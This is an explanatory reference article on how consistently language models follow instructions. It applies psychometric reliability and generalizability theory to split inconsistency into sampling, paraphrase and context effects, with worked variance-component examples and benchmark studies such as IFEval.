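# Measuring how consistently language models follow instructions: separating sampling, paraphrase and context

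## What it means to follow an instruction consistently

Instruction following is the ability of a language model to produce text that meets the requirements in its prompt, such as a length, a format, a language to answer in, or a word to use or leave out. A language model builds its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and usually picks each token by a weighted random draw, so the same prompt can produce some responses that meet a requirement and others that don't. A model may also meet a requirement when it is phrased one way but not another, or in a short exchange but not in a long conversation. Researchers disagree about whether random sampling, phrasing or the surrounding conversation accounts for most of the inconsistency. Ordinary test scores do little to settle this because they count failures without recording their causes.

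Psychometrics, the statistics of psychological and educational testing, has dealt with a similar problem since the early twentieth century. A pupil's essay mark depends on the pupil, the topic, the day and the examiner. Psychometricians developed methods for estimating how much each contributes, and these also apply to language models.

### How a benchmark scores compliance

Much of the research relies on IFEval, a benchmark (a standard set of test prompts with a scoring rule). Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built it from instructions that a short program can check. Checking whether a response runs to 400 words requires almost no judgement, unlike deciding whether its tone is funny. The benchmark has 541 prompts, each containing one or more constraints of 25 kinds, such as a minimum number of words, a forbidden word, an answer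 entirely in lowercase or output in JSON (a structured data format).

To make the prompts, they attached one to three randomly chosen constraints to a plain request. They then used a language model to remove illogical combinations and rephrase the rest, and checked and edited every prompt by hand. They rephrased the prompts because a model might otherwise score well just by handling one stock phrase. Each finished prompt still has only one wording, so when a model fails on it, the cause may be the wording or the requirement itself.

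Compliance is a property of a single response, scored 1 if the response satisfies the instruction and 0 if it does not. IFEval reports compliance as a percentage at two levels. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual constraints that the responses meet. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts for which the response meets every constraint, so a response that meets two constraints out of three scores 0. In late 2023, GPT-4 scored 83.57% at the instruction level and 76.89% at the prompt level on the same responses. Both figures are "strict", meaning that the program checks each response as written. Strict prompt-level accuracy is usually the main figure reported, and it has risen since then. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured 95.9% for GPT-5 after repairing some faulty items.

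A statement about the model, as opposed to one of its responses, needs repetition. Hold the model and its settings fixed, along with the instruction *i*, its wording *w* and the surrounding context *c*, and generate response after response. Each generation is a run. The compliance probability is the chance that a run complies:

p(i, w, c) = P(Y = 1 | i, w, c)

where Y is the 1-or-0 score of a single run. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, use almost the same notation, with one index each for the task, the model, the wording and the run. Nobody observes p directly. Eight passes in ten runs give an estimate of 0.8 with a standard error of about 0.13, which leaves room for a true value of 0.6 or 0.9. A benchmark that takes one response per prompt draws once from each prompt's own p and averages the results.

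### Run, paraphrase, context and scorer

One of the IFEval prompts asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about the best way to get a good night's sleep. Suppose a developer sends this exact prompt ten times, and nine posts pass 400 words but one stops at 385. The prompt didn't change, so the difference comes from the run. The obvious cause is the random draw of tokens, and a setting called temperature controls how random that draw is. At temperature zero the model always takes the most likely token, but even then its output can vary. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran AI agents (models that act through tools) five times on each task, at temperature zero wherever the provider allowed it, and found that agents often failed on tasks they had solved before. For the models at temperature zero, they attribute the variation to rounding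 in the arithmetic and to changes in how a busy server groups its work.

Now suppose the developer writes instead that "the post should be at least 400 words long", a rewording that Dong and colleagues tried. This is a paraphrase because a checker would accept exactly the same posts under either wording. "Around 450 words" is not a paraphrase, because it changes which posts pass. If the model complies on nearly every run with the first wording but on only half with the second, the two wordings have different compliance probabilities, and rerunning just one of them would not reveal the difference. Zhan and colleagues found such a difference when they gave eleven models the same short tasks with an exact word count N, keeping the checker and settings fixed. Compliance was 49.5% with "Answer using exactly N words" and 28.9% with "Avoid using any number of words other than N".

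The developer might also keep the sentence asking for 400 words and change its context. Context includes the system prompt (standing instructions the developer places before the user's message), earlier turns of the conversation, other tasks or constraints in the same prompt, and the software scaffold around an agent. Adding a request for plain-text paragraphs separated by blank lines is a mild change. A system prompt that requires brief answers is an awkward case because it conflicts with the 400-word request. A short post may then be a defensible way to resolve the conflict rather than a failure to follow the instruction.

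The scorer, meaning the program, person or model that decides whether a response complies, can itself introduce inconsistency. Suppose a post has 396 words under a six-word headline. Zhan and colleagues count everything between spaces as a word, including in headlines, so the post has 402 words and is long enough to pass. A rule that excludes headlines would fail it. Zhou and colleagues found a similar problem with an instruction to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". A model may put the sentence in bold, and the asterisks that mark bold type then prevent an exact match.

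They added a second, "loose" score, for which the program also checks the response with the bold and italic marks removed, with the first line removed, with the last line removed, and with every combination of these changes. It records a pass if any version passes. The cake example now passes, but so does a 405-word response to a 400-word limit if its first line has ten words. GPT-4's prompt-level accuracy rose from 76.89% to 79.30% under the loose rule, so the verdict on the same response changed for about 13 of the 541 prompts (calculated for this reference from the published percentages).

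### Three models with the same score

Imagine a benchmark of 100 instructions, one context, a faultless scorer, and three models that all score 80%.

The *fixed-failure* model always passes the same 80 instructions and fails the other 20, whatever the wording. The *run-dependent* model has a 0.8 probability of complying on each run, whatever the instruction or wording. The *wording-dependent* model always gives the same result for a given wording, but it passes each instruction in 80% of its paraphrases and fails it in the rest. If each instruction is run once, in one wording, the fixed-failure model passes 80 and the other two pass 80 on average, with a standard deviation of about four. A single score near 80 is therefore not enough to tell which model produced it.

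Two further tests would distinguish the run-dependent model from the wording-dependent one. For the run-dependent model, the chance that two runs of the same prompt disagree is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so about 32 of the 100 verdicts change on a second run. By the same calculation, replacing each wording with another at random changes about 32 of the wording-dependent model's verdicts.

| Model | Verdicts that change when the same prompts run again | Verdicts that change when the prompts are reworded | What helps the user |
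|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-failure | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | Send the failing instructions to another tool or a person |
| Run-dependent | about 32 | about 32 | Check the response and try again |
| Wording-dependent | 0 | about 32 | Find a wording that works and keep it |

A remedy that works for one of these models does not work for the others. Retrying cuts the run-dependent model's failures from 20% to 4% with a second attempt and to 0.8% with a third, provided the user can tell a good response from a bad one. Retrying the other two models costs money without reducing failures. A fixed wording solves the wording-dependent model's problem for a developer who writes the prompts, but it is of little use to a company whose customers write their own.

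Rabanser and colleagues make a similar argument about agents. They consider an agent that succeeds on a fixed 60% of tasks easier to manage than one that succeeds on any task 60% of the time, because fixed failures permit targeted debugging and guardrails. They propose separate measures for consistency across runs and robustness to rewording. Their consistency measure averages (2p̂ − 1)² over tasks, where p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeed. With many runs and one wording for each instruction, it equals 1 for the invented fixed-failure model, 0.36 for the run-dependent model and 1 for the wording-dependent model (calculated for this reference). Their robustness measure divides accuracy on paraphrased prompts by accuracy on the originals. This ratio is about 1 for all three models, including the wording-dependent model, which scores 80% on both the originals and the paraphrases but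 fails different instructions in each. To detect that model's dependence on wording, a researcher has to compare verdicts instruction by instruction, not just average accuracy.

A model that never fails is consistent in every respect, so it is fair to object that the distinction fades as models improve. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but reply that agents are far from it. The objection is stronger for simple format constraints, where scores are already high. If a model's average accuracy is *a*, the share of verdicts that change between two runs can be at most 2a(1 − a). This limit is 32% at 80% accuracy and just under 8% at GPT-5's 95.9% (calculated for this reference). High accuracy therefore limits how inconsistent a model can be, but it doesn't determine how far below the limit the model falls, or why.

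### Reliability, accuracy and validity

In psychometrics, reliability has a narrower meaning than in everyday speech. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, describe it as the extent to which scores stay consistent over replications of a measurement procedure. Accuracy is a different matter. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, has the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high: it is reliable and it is wrong. A model that writes 380 words every time somebody requires 400 is equally dependable, with a compliance probability of 0. (In AI benchmarks "accuracy" usually means just the percentage of passes, and IFEval uses it that way.)

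A model can also have a reliable benchmark score even if it follows the same instruction on some runs and not others. If a model had a 0.8 probability of complying with each of IFEval's 541 prompts on every run, its total score would vary between runs with a standard deviation of only about 1.7 percentage points. The benchmark would estimate its average compliance rather well, but a user with a single prompt would still have a one in five chance of failure.

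Validity concerns what can be concluded from a score. IFEval's program counts the words in the post about sleep but does not judge its quality, so repeating the word "sleep" 400 times would pass the length check. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can meet checkable constraints, but weaker evidence that it does what people want. An unreliable score cannot be valid because it mostly reflects noise, but a reliable score can easily be invalid. Dong and colleagues found an IFEval item whose prompt required the letter *o* at least six times while its checker required fewer than six, so a response that follows the prompt fails on every run. Lee and Harris note that this kind of bias can reduce validity without affecting reliability.

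### A true score plus error

The oldest formal account of reliability, classical test theory, writes an observed score X as the sum of a true score and an error:

X = T + E

"True" is a slightly misleading word. Lee and Harris define T as the average of the observed scores that would result from endless replications, and E as whatever separates one observed score from that average. T is therefore no hidden, real ability behind the test, and a thermometer that reads two degrees high has a true score two degrees too high. Since the theory takes errors to be unrelated to true scores, the variances add, and the reliability coefficient is the share of variance that belongs to T:

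reliability = Var(T) / Var(X) = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

The coefficient depends on how much the things being compared really differ, as well as on the size of the errors. The three models above all have a true score of 80% on the benchmark, so Var(T) is zero, and a study that ranked them by score would have a reliability of zero, however carefully it was run.

Defining "replication" is a harder problem. Lee and Harris argue that no definition is correct for all purposes, so investigators have to choose one that suits how they will use the scores. The wording-dependent model, for example, always fails on some phrasings of the 400-word instruction. If a replication is another run of one of those prompts, every replication scores 0, so T is 0 and there is no error. If a replication is a fresh paraphrase, T is 0.8 and the same failure is an error of −0.8. The model and its response are the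 same in both cases, but the first definition counts the failure as part of T and the second counts it as error.

A single E is therefore not enough here. Brennan (2025), in *Generalizability Theory*, a teaching module first published in 1992, calls the classical error term "undifferentiated" because it combines everything that varies between replications. Generalizability theory splits this term into variance components, one for each source of error and each combination of sources. The split is useful because different sources need different remedies. Averaging ten runs of one prompt removes much of the error from random sampling, but not the error from the prompt's wording, which is the same in all ten runs.

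Lee and Harris describe the resulting mistake in educational testing. An investigator wants to know whether candidates would keep their rank order with different questions on a different day, but computes a coefficient from a single sitting. The coefficient leaves out variation between days, so it is probably too high. A researcher who runs one wording ten times and reports the agreement as the model's consistency makes the same mistake. The wording-dependent model would produce ten identical verdicts and an apparent standard error of zero, and its estimated compliance would be either 100% or 0%, depending on which wording the researcher happened to pick.

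## How generalizability theory divides up inconsistency

Generalizability theory reduces the risk of this mistake by requiring investigators to state, before they compute anything, which conditions could change from one replication to the next. The first article on it, by Lee Cronbach and two colleagues, appeared in 1963 with the subtitle "a liberalization of reliability theory". Brennan and Liao (2020), in *Generalizability Theory References*, write that most researchers date the theory from a 1972 book by Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, but that its origins arguably reach back to the 1920s, when the statistician R. A. Fisher popularized the analysis of variance. That technique splits the variation in a table of numbers among its rows, columns and other groupings, and generalizability theory uses the same arithmetic.

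The 1972 book replaces the true score with a *universe score*. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory: 1973–1980*, quote its description: "something like the person's mean score over all acceptable observations". The investigator decides which observations are acceptable, just as they choose what counts as a replication. The same model can therefore have several universe scores, and under the theory none of them is the real one.

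### Facets, crossed and nested

Brennan explains the method with an invented investigator, Mary Smith, who wants to measure how well people write. She has everyone write on several topics and has several raters mark every essay. Topics and raters are her facets, which are sets of similar conditions, any of which she would accept. The writers are her objects of measurement. Because every rater marks the essays on every topic, raters and topics are crossed. If she hired a new group of raters for each topic, raters would be nested in topics.

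Smith's data yield seven variance components. Writers account for 0.25, which is the variance of their universe scores. Topics account for 0.06 because some are harder for everyone, and raters for 0.02 because some are stricter with everyone. The interaction between writers and topics is much larger, at 0.15, because the order of the writers changes from topic to topic. For example, one person writes better than another about travel but worse about sport. The interaction between writers and raters is 0.04, and the one between topics and raters is zero. The last 0.12 combines the three-way interaction with variation from anything Smith didn't record.

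A study that estimates components in this way is called a G-study. A D-study then uses those components to predict how precise some other procedure would be, without new data. It divides each component by the number of conditions over which the procedure averages. With three topics and two raters, the writer-by-topic component falls from 0.15 to 0.05, the writer-by-rater component from 0.04 to 0.02, and the remainder from 0.12 to 0.02, since each writer now has six marks.

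### Relative and absolute error

How much of this counts as error depends on what Smith does with the scores. If she only wants to rank the writers, a hard topic doesn't matter because it lowers every writer's score equally. Only interactions involving writers can change the ranking. Their variances add up to the *relative* error variance, σ²(δ), which here is 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.09. If she wants to know whether each writer reaches a fixed standard, a hard topic or a strict rater matters too. The *absolute* error variance, σ²(Δ), also includes the topic and rater components (0.02 and 0.01 after averaging), which brings it to 0.12.

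Each kind of error has its own coefficient. With σ²(τ) for the variance of universe scores:

generalizability coefficient: Eρ² = σ²(τ) / (σ²(τ) + σ²(δ))

index of dependability: Φ = σ²(τ) / (σ²(τ) + σ²(Δ))

Smith's procedure has a generalizability coefficient of 0.74 and an index of dependability of 0.68. The coefficient is enough for a leaderboard that only ranks language models, but a company that requires 95% compliance before it releases a product needs the index, because an easy set of instructions would make every model look ready.

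### Random and fixed facets

Smith regards her three topics as a sample from many she might have used, and would draw new ones if she repeated the study, so topics are a random facet. Brennan also describes a colleague, Sam Jones, who would use the same three topics every time, which makes topics a fixed facet. A writer's knack for one of those topics would then recur in every replication, so the writer-by-topic component moves from error into universe-score variance. The coefficient rises from 0.74 to 0.88 with the same essays and marks, but Jones can't draw conclusions about other topics.

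If every facet were fixed, all error would be zero by definition, which Brennan calls nonsensical. At least one facet has to vary, and in a study of language models, the run can always be that facet.

Studies of language models differ in which factors they treat as fixed. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, had two people and seven language models mark 120 essays by 30 learners of Chinese. They treat raters and individual writing tasks as random, but the type of task as fixed, because every form of the exam contains both a story and an email. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats test items and prompt variants as random, and models and temperature settings as fixed because researchers usually choose those on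 purpose.

Treating prompt variants as random requires that they be exchangeable, meaning that any one could replace any other as a measure of the same thing. Messing therefore holds constant the task, the inserted material, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring mode. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) draws from a wider universe of prompts and treats both a plain prompt and one that asks for step-by-step reasoning as samples of common prompting strategies. Messing would make these separate factors, because switching between them can change what the test measures. It is also disputed whether paraphrases that researchers have picked by hand can count as a random sample.

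### The full model for instruction following

A study of instruction following needs more facets than Smith's. Suppose several models (*m*) receive the same instructions (*i*) in the same contexts (*c*). Each instruction has its own paraphrases (*w*, for wording), since no wording of "answer in JSON" is also a wording of "write at least 400 words". Every model gets every paraphrase in every context, and each such combination, or cell, has several runs (*r*) of its own. The scorer is one program throughout. In Brennan's notation, where a colon means "within", the compliance probability of a cell is then a grand mean plus eleven effects:

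p = μ + ν(m) + ν(i) + ν(c) + ν(w:i) + ν(mi) + ν(mc) + ν(ic) + ν(mw:i) + ν(cw:i) + ν(mic) + ν(mcw:i)

and the score of one run is

Y = p + ν(r)

Each ν is a departure from what the simpler effects predict, and its average is zero. If the effects are uncorrelated, the variance of Y is the sum of twelve components, one for each ν.

| Component | What a large value means |
|---|---|
| σ²(m) | Some models comply more often than others overall |
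| σ²(i) | Some instructions are harder for all the models |
| σ²(c) | Some contexts lower compliance with everything |
| σ²(w:i) | Some wordings of an instruction work better than others, whichever model gets them |
| σ²(mi) | Models fail on different instructions: one miscounts words, another breaks JSON |
| σ²(mc) | Some models lose more than others in, say, a long conversation |
| σ²(ic) | A context damages compliance with some instructions and spares others |
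| σ²(mw:i) | A paraphrase that hurts one model helps another |
| σ²(cw:i) | The wording that works best depends on the context |
| σ²(mic), σ²(mcw:i) | The two previous patterns, or the effect of context on an instruction, differ between models |
| σ²(r) | The same prompt passes on some runs and fails on others |

Because each instruction has its own paraphrases, σ²(w:i) combines the general effect of a phrasing style with the particular effect of that style on one instruction. Zhan and colleagues use the same templates for all their word-count tasks, which crosses wording with task and lets them ask whether negative phrasing does worse in general. Brennan recommends a crossed G-study because its components can be added together to predict those of a nested design, but a nested component can't be split back into its parts.

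Variation due to context can also be counted under another term. Messing counts every change of agent harness (the software that sets an agent's system prompt, tools and loop) as a new prompt variant. Under that definition, a large "prompt" component could come from rewording or from a different set of tools, which the model above treats as separate facets.

The run component also differs from the others. Stanford AIMS Lab shows that, for a score of 0 or 1, it equals the average of p(1 − p) over all cells, where p is a cell's probability of passing. A cell with p = 0.5 contributes 0.25, one with p = 0.95 contributes about 0.05, and one that always passes or always fails contributes nothing. Changing the wording can therefore change the amount of run-to-run variation by moving p towards or away from 0.5.

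Some researchers prefer to work with log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which don't compress differences near 0% and 100%. This can change how much of the variation is attributed to each source. When Messing estimated both versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the share from terms involving prompts rose from 2.7% with probabilities to 6.1% with log-odds, although differences between questions remained by far the largest source. The advantage of probabilities is that they keep run-to-run variation on the same scale as everything else, and Stanford AIMS Lab's decomposition doesn't assume that the effects follow a bell curve.

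With only one run per cell, σ²(r) and σ²(mcw:i) always appear together, so they cannot be estimated separately. For this reason, Anand (2026) used three runs in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a study of language models as judges.

Having several scorers mark one response does not solve the problem. Verhelst (2004), in *Generalizability Theory*, a chapter written for the Council of Europe, discusses a study from PISA, the international survey of school pupils, in which four raters marked each pupil's answers to 15 reading questions. Differences between raters were close to zero, while the interaction between pupils and questions was more than half of the total variance in all five countries he lists. Because each pupil had answered each question only once, a careless slip that lowered all four marks could not be distinguished from a lasting weakness on that question. Similarly, scoring a single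 response with four judge models would measure how far the judges agree, but not whether the next response would pass.

### Models or instructions as the object of measurement

The model says nothing yet about which differences are signal. Suppose first that a buyer wants to rank models. The object of measurement is the model, σ²(m) is the universe-score variance, and all other facets are random. For a benchmark with I instructions, W paraphrases of each, C contexts and R runs per cell, the relative error variance is:

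σ²(δ) = σ²(mi)/I + σ²(mc)/C + σ²(mw:i)/(IW) + σ²(mic)/(IC) + σ²(mcw:i)/(IWC) + σ²(r)/(IWCR)

The absolute error variance adds the components that don't involve models:

σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + σ²(i)/I + σ²(c)/C + σ²(w:i)/(IW) + σ²(ic)/(IC) + σ²(cw:i)/(IWC)

A component's effect on an average depends as much on its denominator as on its size. The run component has the largest denominator, so it can account for most of the variance in single responses and still have almost no effect on a benchmark's average. Messing found this in ratings from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, where noise between repeated calls was large for individual items but made up less than 0.5% of the variance of the mean. A published percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to single responses or to an average. Two people may draw opposite conclusions about how much runs matter from the same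 data because one studies benchmark totals and the other studies individual prompts.

Adding instructions does not reduce the term σ²(mc)/C. A benchmark with a single context therefore has a generalizability coefficient of at most σ²(m) / (σ²(m) + σ²(mc)), however many instructions it contains. Anand derives the same kind of ceiling for benchmarks that rely on a single judge model. For MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the ceiling was 0.60 when the judge could be any of nine models and 0.80 when it came from six current ones. The ceiling cannot be estimated from a study with one context, because the study's estimate of σ²(m) includes σ²(mc). As a result, a model that happens to suit that context looks better in general.

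A developer who has already chosen a model may want to know which instructions it follows reliably. The object of measurement is then the instruction, and the differences in difficulty that were a nuisance for the buyer are what the developer wants to measure. Because the model is fixed and the developer doesn't care whether other models fail on the same instructions, σ²(i) and σ²(mi) both count as signal. If the developer wanted to know which instructions are hard for language models generally, σ²(mi) would be error again.

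The principle behind this switch is that any facet of a design can become the object of study. Shavelson and Webb credit it to Cardinet, Tourneur and Allal, who called it symmetry. The two coefficients can differ greatly. For example, if ten models have nearly equal average compliance and mostly fail on the same instructions, a benchmark's ranking of the instructions will be very dependable, but its ranking of the models will hardly be dependable at all.

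Published studies choose different objects of measurement, so their coefficients can't be compared directly. Song and colleagues treat the students who wrote the essays as the objects, and a difference between two language models as rater error. *Knowledge without Wisdom* uses combinations of an item and an observation as its objects, and also treats models as a source of error. Anand treats the AI system as the object and criticizes earlier applications for addressing annotation quality when the question of interest was about benchmarks. However, Anand's 42 systems are 14 models with three prompt configurations each, so differences between prompt configurations count as signal in that study but would be error in a ranking of the 14 models.

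The variance components are more portable than the coefficients, and Shavelson and Webb consider them the theory's main interest. The components measure how much inconsistency comes from runs, how much from wording and how much from context.

### A worked example with invented numbers

A small example with invented numbers shows how to calculate the components from raw results. One model receives four instructions in a single context. Each instruction has two paraphrases, and the model responds to each paraphrase four times.

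| Instruction | Passes with paraphrase A | Passes with paraphrase B | Pass rate over all eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.25 |

The overall pass rate is 20 out of 32, or 0.625. The calculation uses three *mean squares*, each of which is a sum of squared deviations divided by its number of independent deviations (the degrees of freedom).

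In a cell with pass rate p, the squared deviations of the four runs' scores from p add up to 4p(1 − p). This is 1 for each of the two cells with two passes, 0.75 for the cell with three passes, 0.75 for the cell with one, and 0 for the other four, which totals 3.5. Each of the eight cells has three degrees of freedom, so the mean square for runs is 3.5/24 = 0.146.

*Paraphrases.* The two paraphrases of instruction 1 have the same pass rate. For each of the other three instructions, both paraphrases' pass rates differ from the instruction's average by 0.25. The six squared deviations of 0.0625 add up to 0.375. Each pass rate averages four runs, so the sum of squares is 4 × 0.375 = 1.5. With one degree of freedom per instruction, the mean square is 1.5/4 = 0.375.

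The four instruction averages differ from the overall mean of 0.625 by 0.375, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.375. The squares of these differences add up to 0.3125. Each average covers eight runs, so we multiply by eight to get a sum of squares of 2.5. Dividing by the three degrees of freedom gives a mean square of 0.833.

The mean square for paraphrases is not yet a measure of how much wording matters. Two paraphrases with identical compliance probabilities would still have different pass rates in most small samples, just as two fair coins rarely give the same number of heads. Statistical theory gives the average value of each mean square over many such studies:

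runs: σ²(r)

paraphrases: σ²(r) + 4σ²(w:i)

instructions: σ²(r) + 4σ²(w:i) + 8σ²(i)

Setting these equal to the observed mean squares and solving from the top gives the components:

σ²(r) = 0.146

σ²(w:i) = (0.375 − 0.146)/4 = 0.057

σ²(i) = (0.833 − 0.375)/8 = 0.057

Run-to-run sampling accounts for 56% of the total variance, and paraphrases and instructions for 22% each. Because this study uses one model and one context, σ²(i) includes more than it does in the full statistical model. It also contains the interactions of instruction with model and context, and σ²(w:i) contains the corresponding interactions for wording.

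With only one run per paraphrase, the apparent variance between paraphrases would have averaged 0.057 + 0.146 = 0.203, and 72% of it would have come from sampling. Even with four runs per paraphrase, sampling accounts for 39% of the raw variance between the paraphrases' pass rates. For 0-or-1 scores, two runs of the same prompt disagree with probability 2σ²(r), here 29%, while single runs of two different paraphrases disagree with probability 2(σ²(r) + σ²(w:i)), here 41%. A researcher who rewords the prompts and attributes all of the 41% disagreement to wording would therefore overstate its effect, because 29% of the verdicts would have changed if the same prompts had simply been rerun.

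The estimates from such a small study are very imprecise. They sum to 0.260, but the variance of a pass-or-fail score cannot exceed 0.25. The standard errors, calculated for this reference, are about 0.09 for instructions, 0.07 for paraphrases and 0.04 for runs. They come from a formula that Shavelson and Webb give for normally distributed effects, which is only a rough guide for scores of 0 and 1. Neither of the two estimates of 0.057 is distinguishable from zero. Shavelson and Webb call the estimation of components the "Achilles heel" of the theory. They describe simulations of two-facet designs in which estimates of the universe-score variance had large sampling errors unless a study had at least 800 observations, and a facet needed at least eight conditions for stable estimates.

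The subtraction can give a negative estimate if runs within a cell happen to vary more than expected from the paraphrase averages. This would happen often with the run-dependent model of the previous section, whose true paraphrase component is zero. Researchers usually replace the negative value with zero, as Cronbach and colleagues suggested.

### Test-retest and parallel-forms correlations

Long before psychometricians had variance components, they checked reliability by giving the same test twice, or two versions of it, and correlating the scores. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) extends both methods to language models. Test-retest reliability concerns repeated administrations of a prompt, and parallel-forms reliability concerns prompts with equivalent meanings. Both correlations can be derived from the variance components.

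Verhelst's method is to ask what two scores have in common. Take a pair of single responses from the worked example, for each of many instructions. If both responses come from the same prompt, they share the instruction's effect and the paraphrase's effect, and only the run differs. Their covariance is σ²(i) + σ²(w:i). If they come from different paraphrases of the same instruction, they share only the instruction's effect, and the covariance is σ²(i). Dividing by the total variance of a single response turns each covariance into a correlation:

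test-retest = (σ²(i) + σ²(w:i)) / (σ²(i) + σ²(w:i) + σ²(r)) = 0.115/0.260 = 0.44

parallel forms = σ²(i) / (σ²(i) + σ²(w:i) + σ²(r)) = 0.057/0.260 = 0.22

Subtracting the correlation between paraphrases from the test-retest correlation gives σ²(w:i) divided by the total variance, which is the share due to paraphrase, 22%. The share due to runs is 1 minus the test-retest correlation, here 56%. If a researcher reports both correlations for single responses from the same model, instructions and context, readers can calculate the whole decomposition.

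When each instruction gets one response, the parallel-forms correlation equals both the generalizability coefficient for instructions and the index of dependability. These two coefficients are the same because each instruction has its own paraphrases. An unlucky wording lowers only that instruction's score, so it affects the ranking of instructions as much as the level of their scores.

The three models from the previous section all scored 80%, so they have the same total variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, but for each model that variance is in a different component (all values calculated for this reference).

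| Model | σ²(i) | σ²(w:i) | σ²(r) | Test-retest | Parallel forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-failure | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Run-dependent | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| Wording-dependent | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Worked example | 0.057 | 0.057 | 0.146 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

Neither correlation alone tells all three models apart.

Verhelst's derivation assumes that nothing carries over from the first administration to the second. This is hard to ensure with pupils, who remember the questions. A language model given a fresh prompt has no memory of the previous run, but the software around it may store earlier responses. Anand found that a service relaying requests to the judge models had done this, and 99.8% of the repeated calls initially returned an exact copy. Run-to-run variation therefore appeared to be zero, and a test-retest correlation from those data would have been almost perfect.

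If the pass rate over four runs replaces the single response in the worked example, σ²(r) shrinks to a quarter. The test-retest correlation then rises from 0.44 to 0.76, and the parallel-forms correlation from 0.22 to 0.38. With enough runs, the test-retest correlation approaches 1, but the parallel-forms correlation can't exceed σ²(i)/(σ²(i) + σ²(w:i)), which is 0.5 here, as long as each pass rate comes from a single wording. Averaging one response to each of four paraphrases instead would raise the parallel-forms correlation to 0.53.

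## The case that run-to-run sampling is the main source, and how retesting measures it

In the invented example, random variation between runs accounted for 56% of the variance in single responses. There is a good case that it dominates in real models too, because almost every response involves random draws, while only some instructions have an awkward wording or a distracting context. These draws also affect any test of wording or context, since some verdicts would change if the same prompt were run again.

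### Fifty runs of IFEval

*Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2025) ran each of IFEval's 541 prompts 50 times on each of four open models, at a temperature of 0.7, and calculated a pass rate for every prompt. Unlike the invented fixed-failure model, all four had many prompts with pass rates between 0% and 100%. Each model's best and worst runs of the whole benchmark were 5.6 to 8.3 percentage points apart.

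Their published standard errors imply that differences between runs account for about 30% to 43% of the variance in single responses, depending on the model (calculated for this reference). The rest is variance between prompts. Because IFEval has one wording for each prompt, this remainder combines the difficulty of the instruction with any effects of its wording and context. Difficulty can add to this variance without making a model inconsistent, as when the model always fails a particular instruction. Runs can therefore be the main source of inconsistency with less than half of the total variance, provided they outweigh wording and context. Data with one wording per prompt can't show whether they do.

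The gap between the best and worst runs is weaker evidence than it looks. If every prompt's result varied independently, 50 runs of IFEval would typically span about four to six points (calculated for this reference). Llama 3.1 8B's 8.3-point gap is larger than that. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, its best and worst runs were 18.6 points apart, while independent sampling would give about three. Something, perhaps a software fault, probably affected whole runs at a time, but Zhang and colleagues do not identify it.

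### Prediction noise and data noise

Most benchmarks exist to compare models, so it also matters how large this noise is relative to the differences between them. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured it for more than 100,000 pairs of models. The method starts from a standard identity for the score A of one model on question x with random seed ε:

Var(A) = Var_x(E_ε[A]) + E_x(Var_ε[A])

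total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Data noise arises because some questions are harder than others, so a different but equally good set would have given a different average. Prediction noise arises because the model answers the same question differently on different runs.

Wang then applies the same split to the difference between two models' scores on each question. This *paired* comparison removes the difficulty that the models share. If both pass a question on 30% of runs, that question adds almost nothing to the paired data noise. The two models' random draws are independent, so their prediction variances add instead of cancelling. The *all-pairs* method repeats the calculation for every pair of models on a benchmark to check whether the result holds generally or only for a few unusual pairs.

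At temperatures between 0.7 and 1, paired prediction noise was usually larger than paired data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems that each model answered about 1,000 times, the data standard error was typically less than half the prediction standard error. Averaging over repeated answers therefore makes comparisons much more precise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest difference a researcher can detect between two typical models is about 11 points with one answer per problem and no pairing. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

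Wang's finding is strong evidence that run-to-run variation is large, but it compares that variation only with paired data noise. In the notation of the previous section, pairing removes σ²(i), and most of the remaining data noise is σ²(mi), the tendency of models to fail on different questions. The finding is therefore that σ²(r) usually exceeds σ²(mi). Pairing also removes the effect of a phrasing that misleads both models equally, so run-to-run variation could exceed the paired data noise and still be smaller than the effect of wording.

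Wang's general definition of prediction noise is also broader than the definition of a run used here. It can include prompt formatting, the method of extracting an answer from the response, and the random seed used to train the model. The MATH500 results come from repeated samples, so they measure run-to-run variation. But combining them with the general definition would mean treating some effects of wording and scoring as randomness.

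The balance between prediction noise and data noise also depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, prediction noise was larger at temperature 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. A developer who sets the temperature therefore partly determines how much of a model's inconsistency comes from run-to-run sampling.

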